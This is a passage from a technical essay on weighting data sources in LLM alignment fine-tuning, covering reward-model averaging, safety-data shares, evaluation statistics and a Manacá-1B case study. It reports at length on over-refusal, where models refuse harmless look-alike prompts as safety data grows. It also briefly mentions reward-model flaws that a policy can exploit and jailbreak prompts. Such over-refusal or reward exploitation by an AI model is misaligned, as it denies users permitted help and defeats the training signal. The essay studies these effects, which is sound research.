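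Estimation error should also be a smaller problem here than in economic forecasting. Under the (*m* − 1)/*T* rule, estimating weights for five forecasts from 100 quarters of data is worthwhile only if the possible gain exceeds 4 per cent. With five reward models and 2,000 held-out pairs, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. The rule applies to squared errors, so it is only a rough guide for preference labels.

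But the possible gain may also be tiny. Reward models that start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs are likely, like professional forecasters, to be about equally accurate and to make many of the same mistakes. Estimated weights can improve more on equal ones when the reward models differ in size, training data or quality.

A reward model whose scores are twice as spread out as another's has twice the influence on a plain average, so a team has to put the scores on a common scale for equal weights to give the models equal influence. Past accuracy on held-out pairs may also be a poor guide during reinforcement learning, because the language model learns to write responses that score well, and these may look less and less like those pairs. If the estimated weights give the most influence to a reward model with a flaw that the language model can exploit, they make the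 exploitation worse. Averaging reduces the dependence on any one reward model, but it can't correct a flaw that all of them share.

Two experiments come close to this case. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) combines four criteria for judging responses, not four reward models. On a one-billion-parameter model, equal weights gave a higher average score than any single criterion. Learned weights raised the average from 46.23 to 46.82.

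In the other experiment, Corrado and colleagues used parameter averaging as a baseline. This method combines finished models, as forecasters do, but averages their parameters rather than their outputs. In each of the three settings, they compared an equal average of the specialists with two unequal ones. In two settings, the equal average beat the better unequal one, by 2.1 and 2.7 points. In the third, with helpfulness and coding data, giving the helpfulness specialist three quarters of the weight scored 1.0 point higher than equal weights, while giving it one quarter scored 1.7 points lower.

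## Should safety data get an equal share?

An equal share is usually far more safety data than a model needs. In most experiments that vary the share, using safety data for a few per cent to a tenth of the training examples gives most of the achievable improvement in safety. Larger shares tend to make the model refuse harmless requests or lose general ability. Some training methods tolerate much larger shares, and the content of the safety examples often matters more than their number.

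Equal weighting can still give safety data a good share by accident, because the share depends on how many sources the data is split into. If a team split its general data into nine sources and kept its safety data as one, safety data would get only a tenth of the draws.

### Why a few refusals go a long way

Much safety data teaches a single response, whereas mathematics and coding data contain thousands of different right answers. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of its replies began with "I cannot provide information". They then fine-tuned a model on a mix of harmless instructions and harmful prompts, with the harmful prompts all answered by the same refusal. Within about 100 steps, the model reproduced that refusal almost word for word, even for harmful prompts outside the training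 set. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly, so the speed doesn't show that the model has learned why a request is harmful.

Safety training also wears off. Even after training on varied responses that explained the harm, further fine-tuning on ordinary data raised Mistral-7B's rate of harmful answers from 11 to 70 per cent. This is a reason to keep some safety data in every later stage of training, but not to give it a large share.

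The main drawback of a large share of safety data is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 to 2,048 safety examples whose responses only stated a refusal. With 256 examples, the model complied with about 2.5 per cent of harmful prompts and 46 per cent of harmless look-alikes. With 2,048, the figures were 0.5 and 18 per cent. The extra examples therefore prevented 2 harmful answers per hundred harmful prompts and caused 28 needless refusals per hundred look-alikes. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, adding those examples is worthwhile only for a team that considers a harmful answer at least 14 times as bad as a needless refusal.

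Safety examples that gave reasons without a refusal statement avoided most of this loss. Compliance with the look-alikes was 65 per cent with 256 of these examples and 67 per cent with 1,024. The right amount of safety data therefore depends on how the responses are written.

### Experiments that vary the share

Most of the reduction in harm comes from the first few hundred safety examples. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions and up to 1,000 safety examples, then scored harm from 0 to 4. With randomly chosen safety examples, the first 250 lowered the score from 2.37 to 0.95, the next 250 lowered it to 0.64, and the next 500 only to 0.57. Even 1,000 examples are less than 5 per cent of the mixture. An equal split would have required 20,000 draws from a pool of 2,483 safety examples, using each about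 eight times. The researchers also found that too much safety data made the model reject harmless requests. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), the source of their safety examples, had reported the same problem.

In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) studied how to keep a safe model safe while it learns a new task. They had each model write its own safety examples, then replaced a fraction *r* of the task data with them. Without safety data, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on mathematics raised its rate of unsafe responses on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, from 10.5 to about 23 per cent. With *r* = 0.1, the rate fell below 1 per cent. They varied *r* from 0 to 0.3 on this model and on OLMo 2 7B, and in most cases harm rose again as *r* approached 0.3. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, it rose from 0.86 per cent at *r* = 0.1 to 8.07 per cent.

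Their theory does not predict this rise. The training objective gives the safety loss a weight of λ = *r*/(1 − *r*) relative to the task loss, and the bound on lost safety contains a term proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{1-r}{r}.$$

This is 9 at *r* = 0.1, 2.3 at *r* = 0.3 and 1 for an equal split. The other terms measure how well the synthetic examples match the original safety data and do not depend on *r*. According to the bound, more safety data should therefore bring diminishing gains but no harm.

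Fang and colleagues suspect that a large volume of synthetic data adds noise. Another possible cause is a shortage of difficult examples. The method aims for equal numbers of "easy" examples, which the model already answered safely, and "difficult" ones, where the researchers had to correct its response. But fewer than 10 per cent of the synthetic examples were difficult. If these ran out at larger shares, the rest would be the model's own earlier responses, which could pull it back towards its original behaviour. The rate of 8.07 per cent is not far from the original 10.5.

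A larger share can also damage general ability. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, mixed safety data with about 260,000 general examples and trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. After DPO with 20,000 safety examples, the average score on general tests was about the same as before training. With 60,000, it fell by 7 to 9 points on both models. Using 14,000 chosen safety examples caused no such loss, and Llama scored 0.90 for safety on the researchers' own set of difficult real-world prompts, compared with 0.78 when trained with the 60,000.

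That comparison favors the smaller set, because the researchers also changed the training algorithm to concentrate on the most relevant parts of each response. On BeaverTails, a public safety test, the larger set still scored slightly higher, 0.993 against 0.982. In separate experiments with ordinary DPO, however, they achieved good safety with about 13,000 well-chosen examples, instead of the roughly 60,000 they had otherwise needed.

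Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, started with an equal split of 4,000 safety examples and 4,000 general ones, then increased the general examples to as many as 20,000. The safety examples were jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Training updated all of each model's parameters. Adding general data preserved more general ability but reduced the gain in safety. Because the number of safety examples stayed the same, the general data must have weakened their effect. No share was best for both goals, so a team would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

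In contrast, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFEPATH* that the share hardly mattered. Their method trains a reasoning model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first", and leaves the rest of the reasoning untrained. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a safety share of 10 per cent (only eight examples) greatly reduced harmful responses and lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, by about 1 per cent. Raising the share to 100 per cent changed little. The wording of the phrase did matter. When the model was trained to begin with "I think it's a harmful request" instead, it scored 47.6 on MATH500, a mathematics test, compared with 84.0 for the original phrase.

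The table shows safety data in these experiments as a share of all training examples. It also includes *Llama 2* (2023), in which Meta varied the amount of safety data in preference tuning while keeping the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples.

| Study | Models | Safety share | Result as the share rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0–5% | Harm falls quickly, then levels off from about 2% |
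| *Llama 2* | Llama 2 | 0–10% | No notable loss of helpfulness |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B | 5–19% | General ability steady at 7%, much lower at 19% |
| Fang and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | 0–30% | Harm low at 10%, often higher near 30% |
| Mou and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 17–50% | Safety improves, general ability declines |
| Jeung and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10–100% | Little change |

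These results suggest that leaving out safety data does a lot of damage, that including a few per cent prevents most of it, and that the disadvantages of adding more build up gradually. The best evidence for a sharper optimum is that Fang and colleagues found harm rising again, but even at a safety share of 0.3, Llama 3 was much safer than with no safety data. Their experiments measured harm and task accuracy but not over-refusal, so they don't show all the disadvantages of a large share.

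Equal shares can work well in preference tuning, as they did for Corrado and colleagues with helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) tested different compositions of safety-tuning data on a small Portuguese-language model and found no reliable difference between mixtures at 30, 40 and 50 per cent.

### The quality of the data and the training method

Changing the safety dataset can matter much more than changing its share. Fang and colleagues compared their synthetic examples with two public datasets, keeping the share of safety data at 10 per cent. Averaged over five tasks, Llama 3 gave unsafe responses to 6.3 per cent of the test prompts when trained without safety data, 0.6 per cent with the synthetic examples, and 31.6 per cent with BeaverTails, one of the public datasets. Public safety datasets can contain unsafe responses, and giving a bad source a larger share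 makes the model less safe.

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of two safety datasets while fine-tuning three models on GSM8K. Adding more BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis, a cleaner dataset, greatly reduced the success rate of attacks, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suggest that the models overfit to a narrow range of risks. The safer models generally also refused more harmless prompts. A team that estimated the best share using BeaverTails would choose one close to zero, which would be wrong for Aegis.

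Much of the trade-off that Mou and colleagues found also disappeared when they switched to LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional parameters. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Safety share | Successful attacks (WildJailbreak) | Mathematics score (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.1% | 71.2 |
| All parameters | 100% | 0.1% | 60.4 |
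| All parameters | 25% | 16.3% | 61.4 |
| LoRA | 100% | 7.8% | 70.2 |

With LoRA and no general data, the model was safer than with the 25 per cent mixture and kept nearly all of its mathematical ability. Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA confines the safety training to changes that barely interfere with what the model already does. However, their comparison does not measure over-refusal, and an earlier experiment suggests that training on safety data alone would increase it. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) used LoRA to train a model that handles images and text on safety data alone. The model stayed as helpful as before on ordinary tests but began to refuse harmless XSTest questions. Adding 5,000 general examples largely solved the problem, and it hardly mattered whether they came from the model's original training data or from an unrelated text dataset.

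### Does the best share carry over to other models?

A rough share of safety data carries over from one model to another better than an exact one. Fang and colleagues chose a share of 0.1 based on two models and then used it on four. It reduced harm on all of them, but by very different amounts. The average rate of unsafe responses fell from 16.4 to 10.7 per cent on Qwen2.5 and from 45.5 to 13.7 per cent on Mistral. Most models lost little accuracy on their new tasks, but Mistral's score on WinoGrande, a commonsense test, fell from 82 to 73 per cent.

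The amount of safety data that causes over-refusal varies even more. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) trained four models with DPO on safety data. Three of the four made most of their safety gains within the first 2,000 examples. Beyond that point, Llama-3.1-70B began to over-refuse, and with nearly 4,000 examples it rejected over 20 per cent of harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B stayed stable for longer, but with 50,000 examples it rejected up to 35 per cent of prompts on the same test and 70 per cent on a harder version. Qwen2.5-72B showed no such increase in over-refusal, even with 100,000 examples.

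The two Llama models are hard to compare because the larger one was trained with a learning rate ten times higher. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen had the same learning rate and batch size, so the difference between them probably comes from the models themselves.

The best share of safety data can also depend on model size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to reach similar safety, so the developers used different mixtures for different sizes. A team that tuned the share on a small proxy model and copied it to a large one would probably use too much safety data, even if it had made many proxy runs.

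### A rough share or a tuned one

Many teams pick a small round number for the share of safety data instead of weighting it equally or tuning it. *Think Before Refusal* (2025), for example, used 200 safety examples in a set of 2,000, citing earlier evidence that a little safety data has a large effect. The mix also often reflects the data available to developers rather than what works best, according to *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026).

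A fixed share of 10 per cent is a prior choice, since it relies on what other teams have learned. Like equal weighting, it adds no variance, but it can be much closer to the best share. With one general source, 10 per cent is closer than an equal split whenever the best safety share is below 30 per cent. If the best share is 20 per cent, the prior choice misses by 10 percentage points and the equal split by 30, so on a quadratic curve the equal split has nine times the regret. The real curve is lopsided, so this ratio is only a rough guide, and a prior choice close to zero would be much worse than the quadratic curve suggests.

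Tuning can improve on 10 per cent, but the improvement may be hard to measure. Suppose a team compares two shares on 250 harmless prompts, and the true refusal rate is about 10 per cent for both. The standard error is 1.9 percentage points for each measured rate and, if the errors are independent, about 2.7 points for the difference. The team could not reliably detect a real difference of two points, and variation between training runs would make it harder still. The comparison would easily reveal a jump to 35 per cent, such as the one in Llama-3.1-8B.

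This favours a coarse search. A team could train with 3, 10 and 25 per cent safety data, measure harm and over-refusal, and stop there unless the differences were large. Choosing between 8 and 11 per cent would take far more prompts and runs, and the answer could change with the next model or version of the safety data.

The result also depends on how the team weighs harmful answers against needless refusals. The *Refuse without Refusal* results imply very different amounts of safety data for a team that weights the two errors equally and for one that considers a harmful answer 20 times as bad as a needless refusal.

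### Equal shares within the safety data

Equal weighting makes more sense among categories of harm, such as violence, fraud and hate speech. Examples from these categories play the same role, and learning to refuse one kind of request probably helps with the others. Pham and colleagues compared random selection with equal numbers from each category. With 150 safety examples, the harm score was 1.48 for random selection and 1.32 for equal numbers. Adding about 30 random examples would have given the same improvement, judging by how quickly the score fell as more were added. With 500 examples, both methods scored 0.64. The confidence intervals overlapped at every size, so the gain may be smaller than it looks.

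Using only refusals of harmful requests also helped. When Pham and colleagues did this while keeping equal numbers per category, the score with 150 examples fell further, to 1.19. The *DataRx* experiments used this combined method as a baseline, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows the average attack success rate after fine-tuning on seven tasks. The last column is for DataRx itself, which selects refusals that differ most from the model's current response.

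| Safety data | Model | No safety data | Random | Equal per category, refusals only | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 13.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| | Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 37.8 | 32.9 | 30.0 |
| BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 59.2 | 27.9 | 13.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 50.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| | Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 71.7 | 62.4 |

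The equal-category method beat random selection every time, but much of its lead on BeaverTails probably came from filtering out bad responses. On Aegis, DataRx beat the equal-category method by only one to three points. Equal weights across categories are therefore a reasonable default for clean data, but noisy data need filtering first. DPO experiments by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also suggest that the exact balance of topics matters little. Training on six topics instead of one did not significantly reduce the success of attacks, but adding more data did.

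Equal weights are harder to defend when the kinds of safety data teach different things. Tan and colleagues divided prompts into those that mention dangerous facts or terms, those that express harmful intent, and those that do both. Safety on prompts with harmful intent stopped improving after about 3,000 examples. Safety on prompts with dangerous content kept improving, perhaps because the model had to learn which substances, slurs or events were dangerous. They settled on 10,000 examples of dangerous content, 3,000 of harmful intent and 1,000 of both. An equal split of the same total would cut the first group to about 4,700, even though adding data to that group still improved safety.

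Harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes teach a model opposite responses. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training on harmful prompts alone with adding an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the added prompts cut refusals of such harmless prompts from 74–84 per cent to 30–51 per cent, while the success rate of attacks rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Because the comparison was with using no look-alikes, it supports including them but does not show that equal numbers are best. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe requests into safety training, but two of their models refused many harmless prompts. For Llama 3, Meta tuned the ratio of harmful to borderline prompts and used more borderline ones in riskier areas.

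## How should a small curated alignment dataset be weighted?

A team with a few thousand curated examples can often retrain its model many times, because each run is short. The size of its test set limits it more, because a few hundred prompts are too few to measure most differences between sensible mixtures. Such a team does best to start from a reasonable default, look only for large improvements, and distrust finely tuned weights.

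### What a small test can detect

Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 10 per cent of dangerous prompts, and the team tests it on 200 of them. The standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{200}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 percentage points. For the difference between two mixtures tested independently, it is about 3 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts a comparison needs. With a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ between two rates, it becomes

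$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2\,\mathrm{cov}}{\delta^2}.$$

The covariance is zero if the models trained on the two mixtures are tested on separate prompts. If both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, the covariance is positive and the team needs fewer prompts. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results.

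| True harmful-response rates | Separate prompts, per mixture | Shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 1,900 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 350 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 100 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the difference between two models' scores usually varied about as much as one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation may well be higher for two models trained from the same base model on different mixtures.

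Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces variance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. In Miller's example, where the prompts range evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per prompt remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but however many are sampled, they can't remove more than two thirds. On HumanEval's 164 coding problems, Wang puts the standard error of a typical difference at 6 points with separate analysis, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with pairing and averaging over many answers.

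These formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Safety tests often apply several jailbreak templates to each request, so 200 prompts made from 20 requests may carry little more information than 20 independent prompts. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

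Adding prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If the true harmful-response rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, detecting a difference of δ takes about 16(σ/δ)² runs per mixture, even with unlimited prompts. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per mixture, and detecting a 5-point difference takes two. More runs can't replace prompts either, because all runs evaluated on the same test share the sampling error from its choice of prompts.

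### The best of several mixtures

Choosing the best result adds another bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose ten mixtures all have a true harmful-response rate of 10 per cent, and a team measures each on 200 prompts. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten measured rates is on average 1.54 standard errors too low, or about 3.3 percentage points. The team would then report a rate of about 6.7 per cent for a mixture that is no better than the other nine.

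Shared prompts reduce the bias because an unusually easy set of prompts lowers all ten rates together and doesn't affect which mixture wins. At a correlation of 0.5, the bias falls to 2.3 points. To remove the bias, the team has to retest the winner and the default on prompts it didn't use to choose the winner.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect in systems that repeatedly propose new instructions for a language model and keep those that score well. With 16 test items, the gain after 19 rounds looked 10.8 points larger than it was. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items gave an unbiased estimate, with a smaller typical error than reusing 64 items from the selection process. A statistical correction removed most of the bias on average, but its errors in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026)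 found that correcting leaderboard scores reduced their inflation but left near-tied models hard to rank.

A test on fresh prompts therefore gives an unbiased estimate, but not necessarily a precise one. If the team uses the result to choose another mixture, those prompts become part of the selection, and testing the new mixture requires new prompts.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Few teams read thousands of responses themselves. Most ask another language model to label each response, and this judge makes mistakes that extra prompts don't average out. Let θ be the true harmful-response rate, $q_1$ the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and $q_0$ the share of harmless ones that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the expected measured rate is

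$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0).$$

Suppose a judge flags 90 per cent of harmful responses and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If a model trained on one mixture gives harmful responses 10 per cent of the time, and a model trained on another does so 12 per cent of the time, the measured rates will be 13.5 and 15.2 per cent. Both are too high, but they rank the mixtures correctly. The ranking can reverse if the judge's errors depend on the mixture. Suppose the second mixture also teaches the model to word its refusals more plainly, so that the judge wrongly flags only 2 per cent of its harmless responses. Its measured rate is then 12.6 per cent, which is lower than the first mixture's 13.5 per cent even though the first is safer. Testing on more prompts would not correct this error and would make the team more confident in the wrong ranking.

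Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's labels put it 12.7 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. A method that used human labels for each model separately put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Two models trained from the same base on different mixtures should differ less than Gemma and Qwen do. But safety data change how a model words its refusals, which could affect a judge's labels.

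If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards to the true rate. Writing *f* for the false-alarm rate, $1-q_0$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - f}{q_1 - f}.$$

The team has to estimate $q_1$ and *f* from responses that people have labelled, which adds noise. In the example above, 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled responses would leave a standard error of 2.3 points even with unlimited test prompts. Nearly all of that error comes from estimating the false-alarm rate, because harmless responses are much more common. Most of the labels should therefore go to harmless responses. With a 200-prompt test, it may be simpler for people to read every response.

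### A worked case: Manacá-1B

The report on *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, the small Portuguese-language model, describes the failed attempts as well as the final recipe, and shows how these problems arise in an ordinary project.

They first adjusted their safety SFT mixture by trial and error, using 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts. One version had 1,539 refusals but only 200 general examples, and the model trained on it refused 17 of the harmless prompts. With 1,700 general examples, the model refused 8, and after they also added more examples of helpful answers, it refused 4. The drop from 17 to 8 is about 2.4 standard errors and probably real, but the drop from 8 to 4 is only 1.3 and could easily be chance.

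The developers then ran a more careful experiment. They kept the refusals and the helpful examples fixed and varied the share of general data from 10 to 60 per cent, with one training run for each share. The table shows five of the six runs. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of harmful prompts refused and the percentage of harmless prompts not refused.

| General data | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) | Combined score |
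|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 | 81 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 | 92 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 | 92 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 | 91 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 | 91 |

The developers recommend 40 per cent general data and describe 40 to 50 per cent as the best range, though they call this finding exploratory. The table shows only that 10 per cent is too little. From 30 per cent upwards, the combined scores lie within two points of one another. If the 40 per cent model had failed on one more harmful prompt, its score would have dropped by three points, from the highest of the five to the second lowest. The developers also added the general data to a fixed set of other examples, so the 60 per cent dataset is more than twice the size of the 10 per cent one. If every model made the same number of passes over its dataset, those with more general data also trained for longer.

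The developers tested the final model on a larger set of 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts. It refused 97.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 9.2 per cent of the harmless ones. They used these larger tests to compare the model with other developers' models, not to compare mixtures. They suggest repeating the scan with 150 to 300 prompts of each kind. But if the true rates of needless refusal at 40 and 50 per cent matched the measured 8.8 and 5.9 per cent, telling them apart would take more than 1,200 separate prompts per mixture.

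The larger tests also show that pairing doesn't always help. The final model and one of its rivals each refused 17 of the 184 harmless prompts, but they refused none of the same ones. Refusals would probably overlap more between models from the same base.

Scoring errors mattered as well. A rule that searched for typical refusal phrases counted 6 of the 218 responses to harmful prompts as failures. The developers read the six and found that four were refusals in other words and only one was a harmful answer. The rate of harmful answers was 0.5 per cent, not 2.8 per cent. In a separate conversation test with six safety prompts, the judge model returned a refusal instead of a score for two of the prompts, whatever the response. The software averaged the other four without a warning, and eight earlier reports by the project had the same gap. The gap affected every model equally here, but if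 a judge failed to score the most explicit responses and scored the rest, the average would favour the less safe mixture.

Training metrics cannot replace such tests. In an earlier DPO attempt, the Manacá team's model learned to score the right response higher in almost every training pair, but it refused none of the 16 harmful test prompts.

### Going part of the way

A team that does estimate weights needn't use them in full. Shrinkage starts from equal shares *u* and moves a fraction *s* of the way to the tuned weights ŵ:

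$$w_s = u + s\,(\hat w - u), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

As in the earlier comparison of regrets, let $d = w^* - u$ be the distance from equal to the best weights, and let the tuned weights be right on average with covariance *V*. The error of the compromise is

$$w_s - w^* = s\,(\hat w - w^*) - (1-s)\,d.$$

The cross term averages to zero, so with $A = d^\top H d$ and $B = \operatorname{tr}(HV)$ the expected regret is

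$$R(s) = \tfrac12\big[s^2B + (1-s)^2A\big].$$

Setting the derivative, $sB - (1-s)A$, to zero gives

$$s^* = \frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad R(s^*) = \tfrac12\,\frac{AB}{A+B}.$$

This is always lower than the regret of equal shares, *A*/2, and the regret of fully tuned shares, *B*/2, as long as neither *A* nor *B* is zero. In the two-source example, *h* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.1, so *A* = 0.004. If the noise per run is τ = 0.02, then *B* = 0.0125 and the best *s* is about 0.24.

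| Noise per run (τ) | Equal shares | Tuned | Best *s* | Regret at best *s* | Regret at *s* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0020 | 0.0004 | 0.84 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| 0.010 | 0.0020 | 0.0016 | 0.56 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.0063 | 0.24 | 0.0015 | 0.0021 |

The difficulty is that *s* depends on *d*, which is what the team is trying to find out. It could substitute the measured distance, ŵ − *u*, but noise makes this too long: the average of $(\hat w-u)^\top H(\hat w-u)$ is *A* + *B*, not *A*. Allowing for that gives

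$$\hat s = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{(\hat w-u)^\top H(\hat w-u)}\Big).$$

If the noise is normal, this rule's expected regret at τ = 0.02 is about 0.0033, roughly half that of the tuned share but still more than the 0.0020 of equal shares, even though the calculation assumes the team knows *h* and *B* exactly. With only two sources, one noisy distance must determine both the direction and the size of the move. More sources give more information about how far to shrink.

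Fixing *s* at one half requires no estimation. The resulting regret is a quarter of the sum of the regrets at the two extremes, so it is lower than both unless one of them is more than three times the other. In the last row of the table the ratio is just over three, and setting *s* to one half does slightly worse than equal shares.

None of this corrects a bias in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, the best share was 0.45 for the small proxy models but 0.60 for the full model. Moving halfway from 0.50 to the tuned share gives 0.475 and a regret of 0.0031, which is lower than the tuned share's 0.0045 but higher than the regret from staying at 0.50. The formulas hold for any fixed starting point, so the default can also be pooled shares, as in *Olmix*.

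Forecasters have used shrinkage for decades, with mixed results. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) combine forecasts of US stock returns, estimating the weights on one period and choosing how far to shrink them on the next. For forecasts one month ahead, the best blend was close to equal weights. It beat the historical average return, while equal weights and fully optimised weights each did worse than that average. For forecasts a year or more ahead, weights closer to the optimised ones did better. The gains were smaller when they extended the data to 2024.

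A team could separate the two steps in the same way by training models at *s* = 0, ½ and 1 and testing them on new prompts. It would then have to choose only *s* from fresh data, rather than a weight for every source.

### Dropping sources and averaging the rest

Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, built the shrinkage into the estimation itself. Their "egalitarian lasso" chooses weights $\beta_i$ for *K* forecasts by minimising

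$$\sum_t \Big(y_t - \sum_i \beta_i f_{it}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \Big|\beta_i - \frac1K\Big|,$$

where $y_t$ is the outcome and $f_{it}$ is forecast *i*. An ordinary lasso penalises the size of each weight and so pushes weights to zero. This version penalises departures from 1/*K*, and a large λ gives the plain average.

They tested it on forecasts of euro-area growth by 23 professional forecasters, using at most 20 past quarters to set the weights. With more forecasters than quarters, unpenalised regression was impossible. The plain average had a typical error (root mean squared) of 1.50. The egalitarian lasso also scored 1.50, even with the best λ chosen in hindsight, because the best choice was to shrink the weights all the way to equality. A two-step version that first dropped most of the forecasters and then averaged the remaining three or so reached 1.40, again with hindsight. A simpler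 rule used whichever average of up to six forecasters had done best recently. It needed no hindsight and reached 1.38. Neither improvement over the plain average was statistically significant (p = 0.15 and 0.11).

As in Elliott and Liao's simulations, any gain came from choosing which forecasts to average. The two-step version often kept forecasters with poor overall records, presumably because their errors offset those of the others. This suggests that a training data source shouldn't be dropped merely because a model trained on it alone scores badly.

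*On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) studies forecast combinations whose weights, like mixture weights, can't be negative and must add up to one. A heavy penalty again leads to averaging a chosen subset. Forecasters can check every subset by arithmetic, but a team with ten data sources would need a training run for each of 1,023 subsets. Leaving out one source at a time is more realistic and takes eleven runs, but those comparisons are as noisy as any others. It is safer to drop sources for problems people can see by reading them, such as wrong labels, unsafe responses or near-copies of other data.

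### Rules with a single setting

Temperature sampling and caps on repetition also lie between pooling and equal shares, and neither needs an estimate for each source. Chen, Miao and colleagues describe UniMax, which samples sources equally until one reaches a maximum number of passes, then shares the remaining draws among the others. In the earlier example, with 72,000 draws, a cap of four passes limits the safety data to 8,000 draws and leaves 32,000 each for chat and code.

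| Rule | Chat | Code | Safety | Passes over safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 83% | 14% | 3% | 1 |
| Temperature 2 | 63% | 26% | 11% | 4.1 |
| Equal, at most two passes | 67% | 28% | 6% | 2 |
| Equal, at most four passes | 44% | 44% | 11% | 4 |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 12 |

A cap also partly solves the problem of deciding what counts as a source. Under equal weighting without a cap, splitting the chat data in two reduced the safety data's draws by a quarter. With a cap of four passes, the safety data still gets 8,000 draws, and the split changes only the balance between chat and code.

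Someone has to choose a setting for each rule. Chen, Miao and colleagues note that no one temperature suits every combination of source sizes, and that a badly chosen cap can hurt the large sources. Most of the experience with both rules comes from pretraining. Both rules use only the number of examples in each source, so they give the same weight to good and bad sources of the same size.

### A procedure for small teams

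Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. Each step ends with the evidence for it.

1. Read a sample from every source before choosing any weights. Merge near-copies, and repair or drop sources with many wrong labels or unsafe responses. *Tested:* in fine-tuning experiments, removing misordered preference pairs improved models, and adding poor safety data made them less safe.

2. Choose a default between pooling and equal shares, with no more than about four passes over any source and roughly 10 per cent safety data. In the three-source example, temperature 2 and the four-pass cap both come close to this. *Partly tested:* the safety share comes from fine-tuning experiments and the cap from pretraining. Combining them is an inference.

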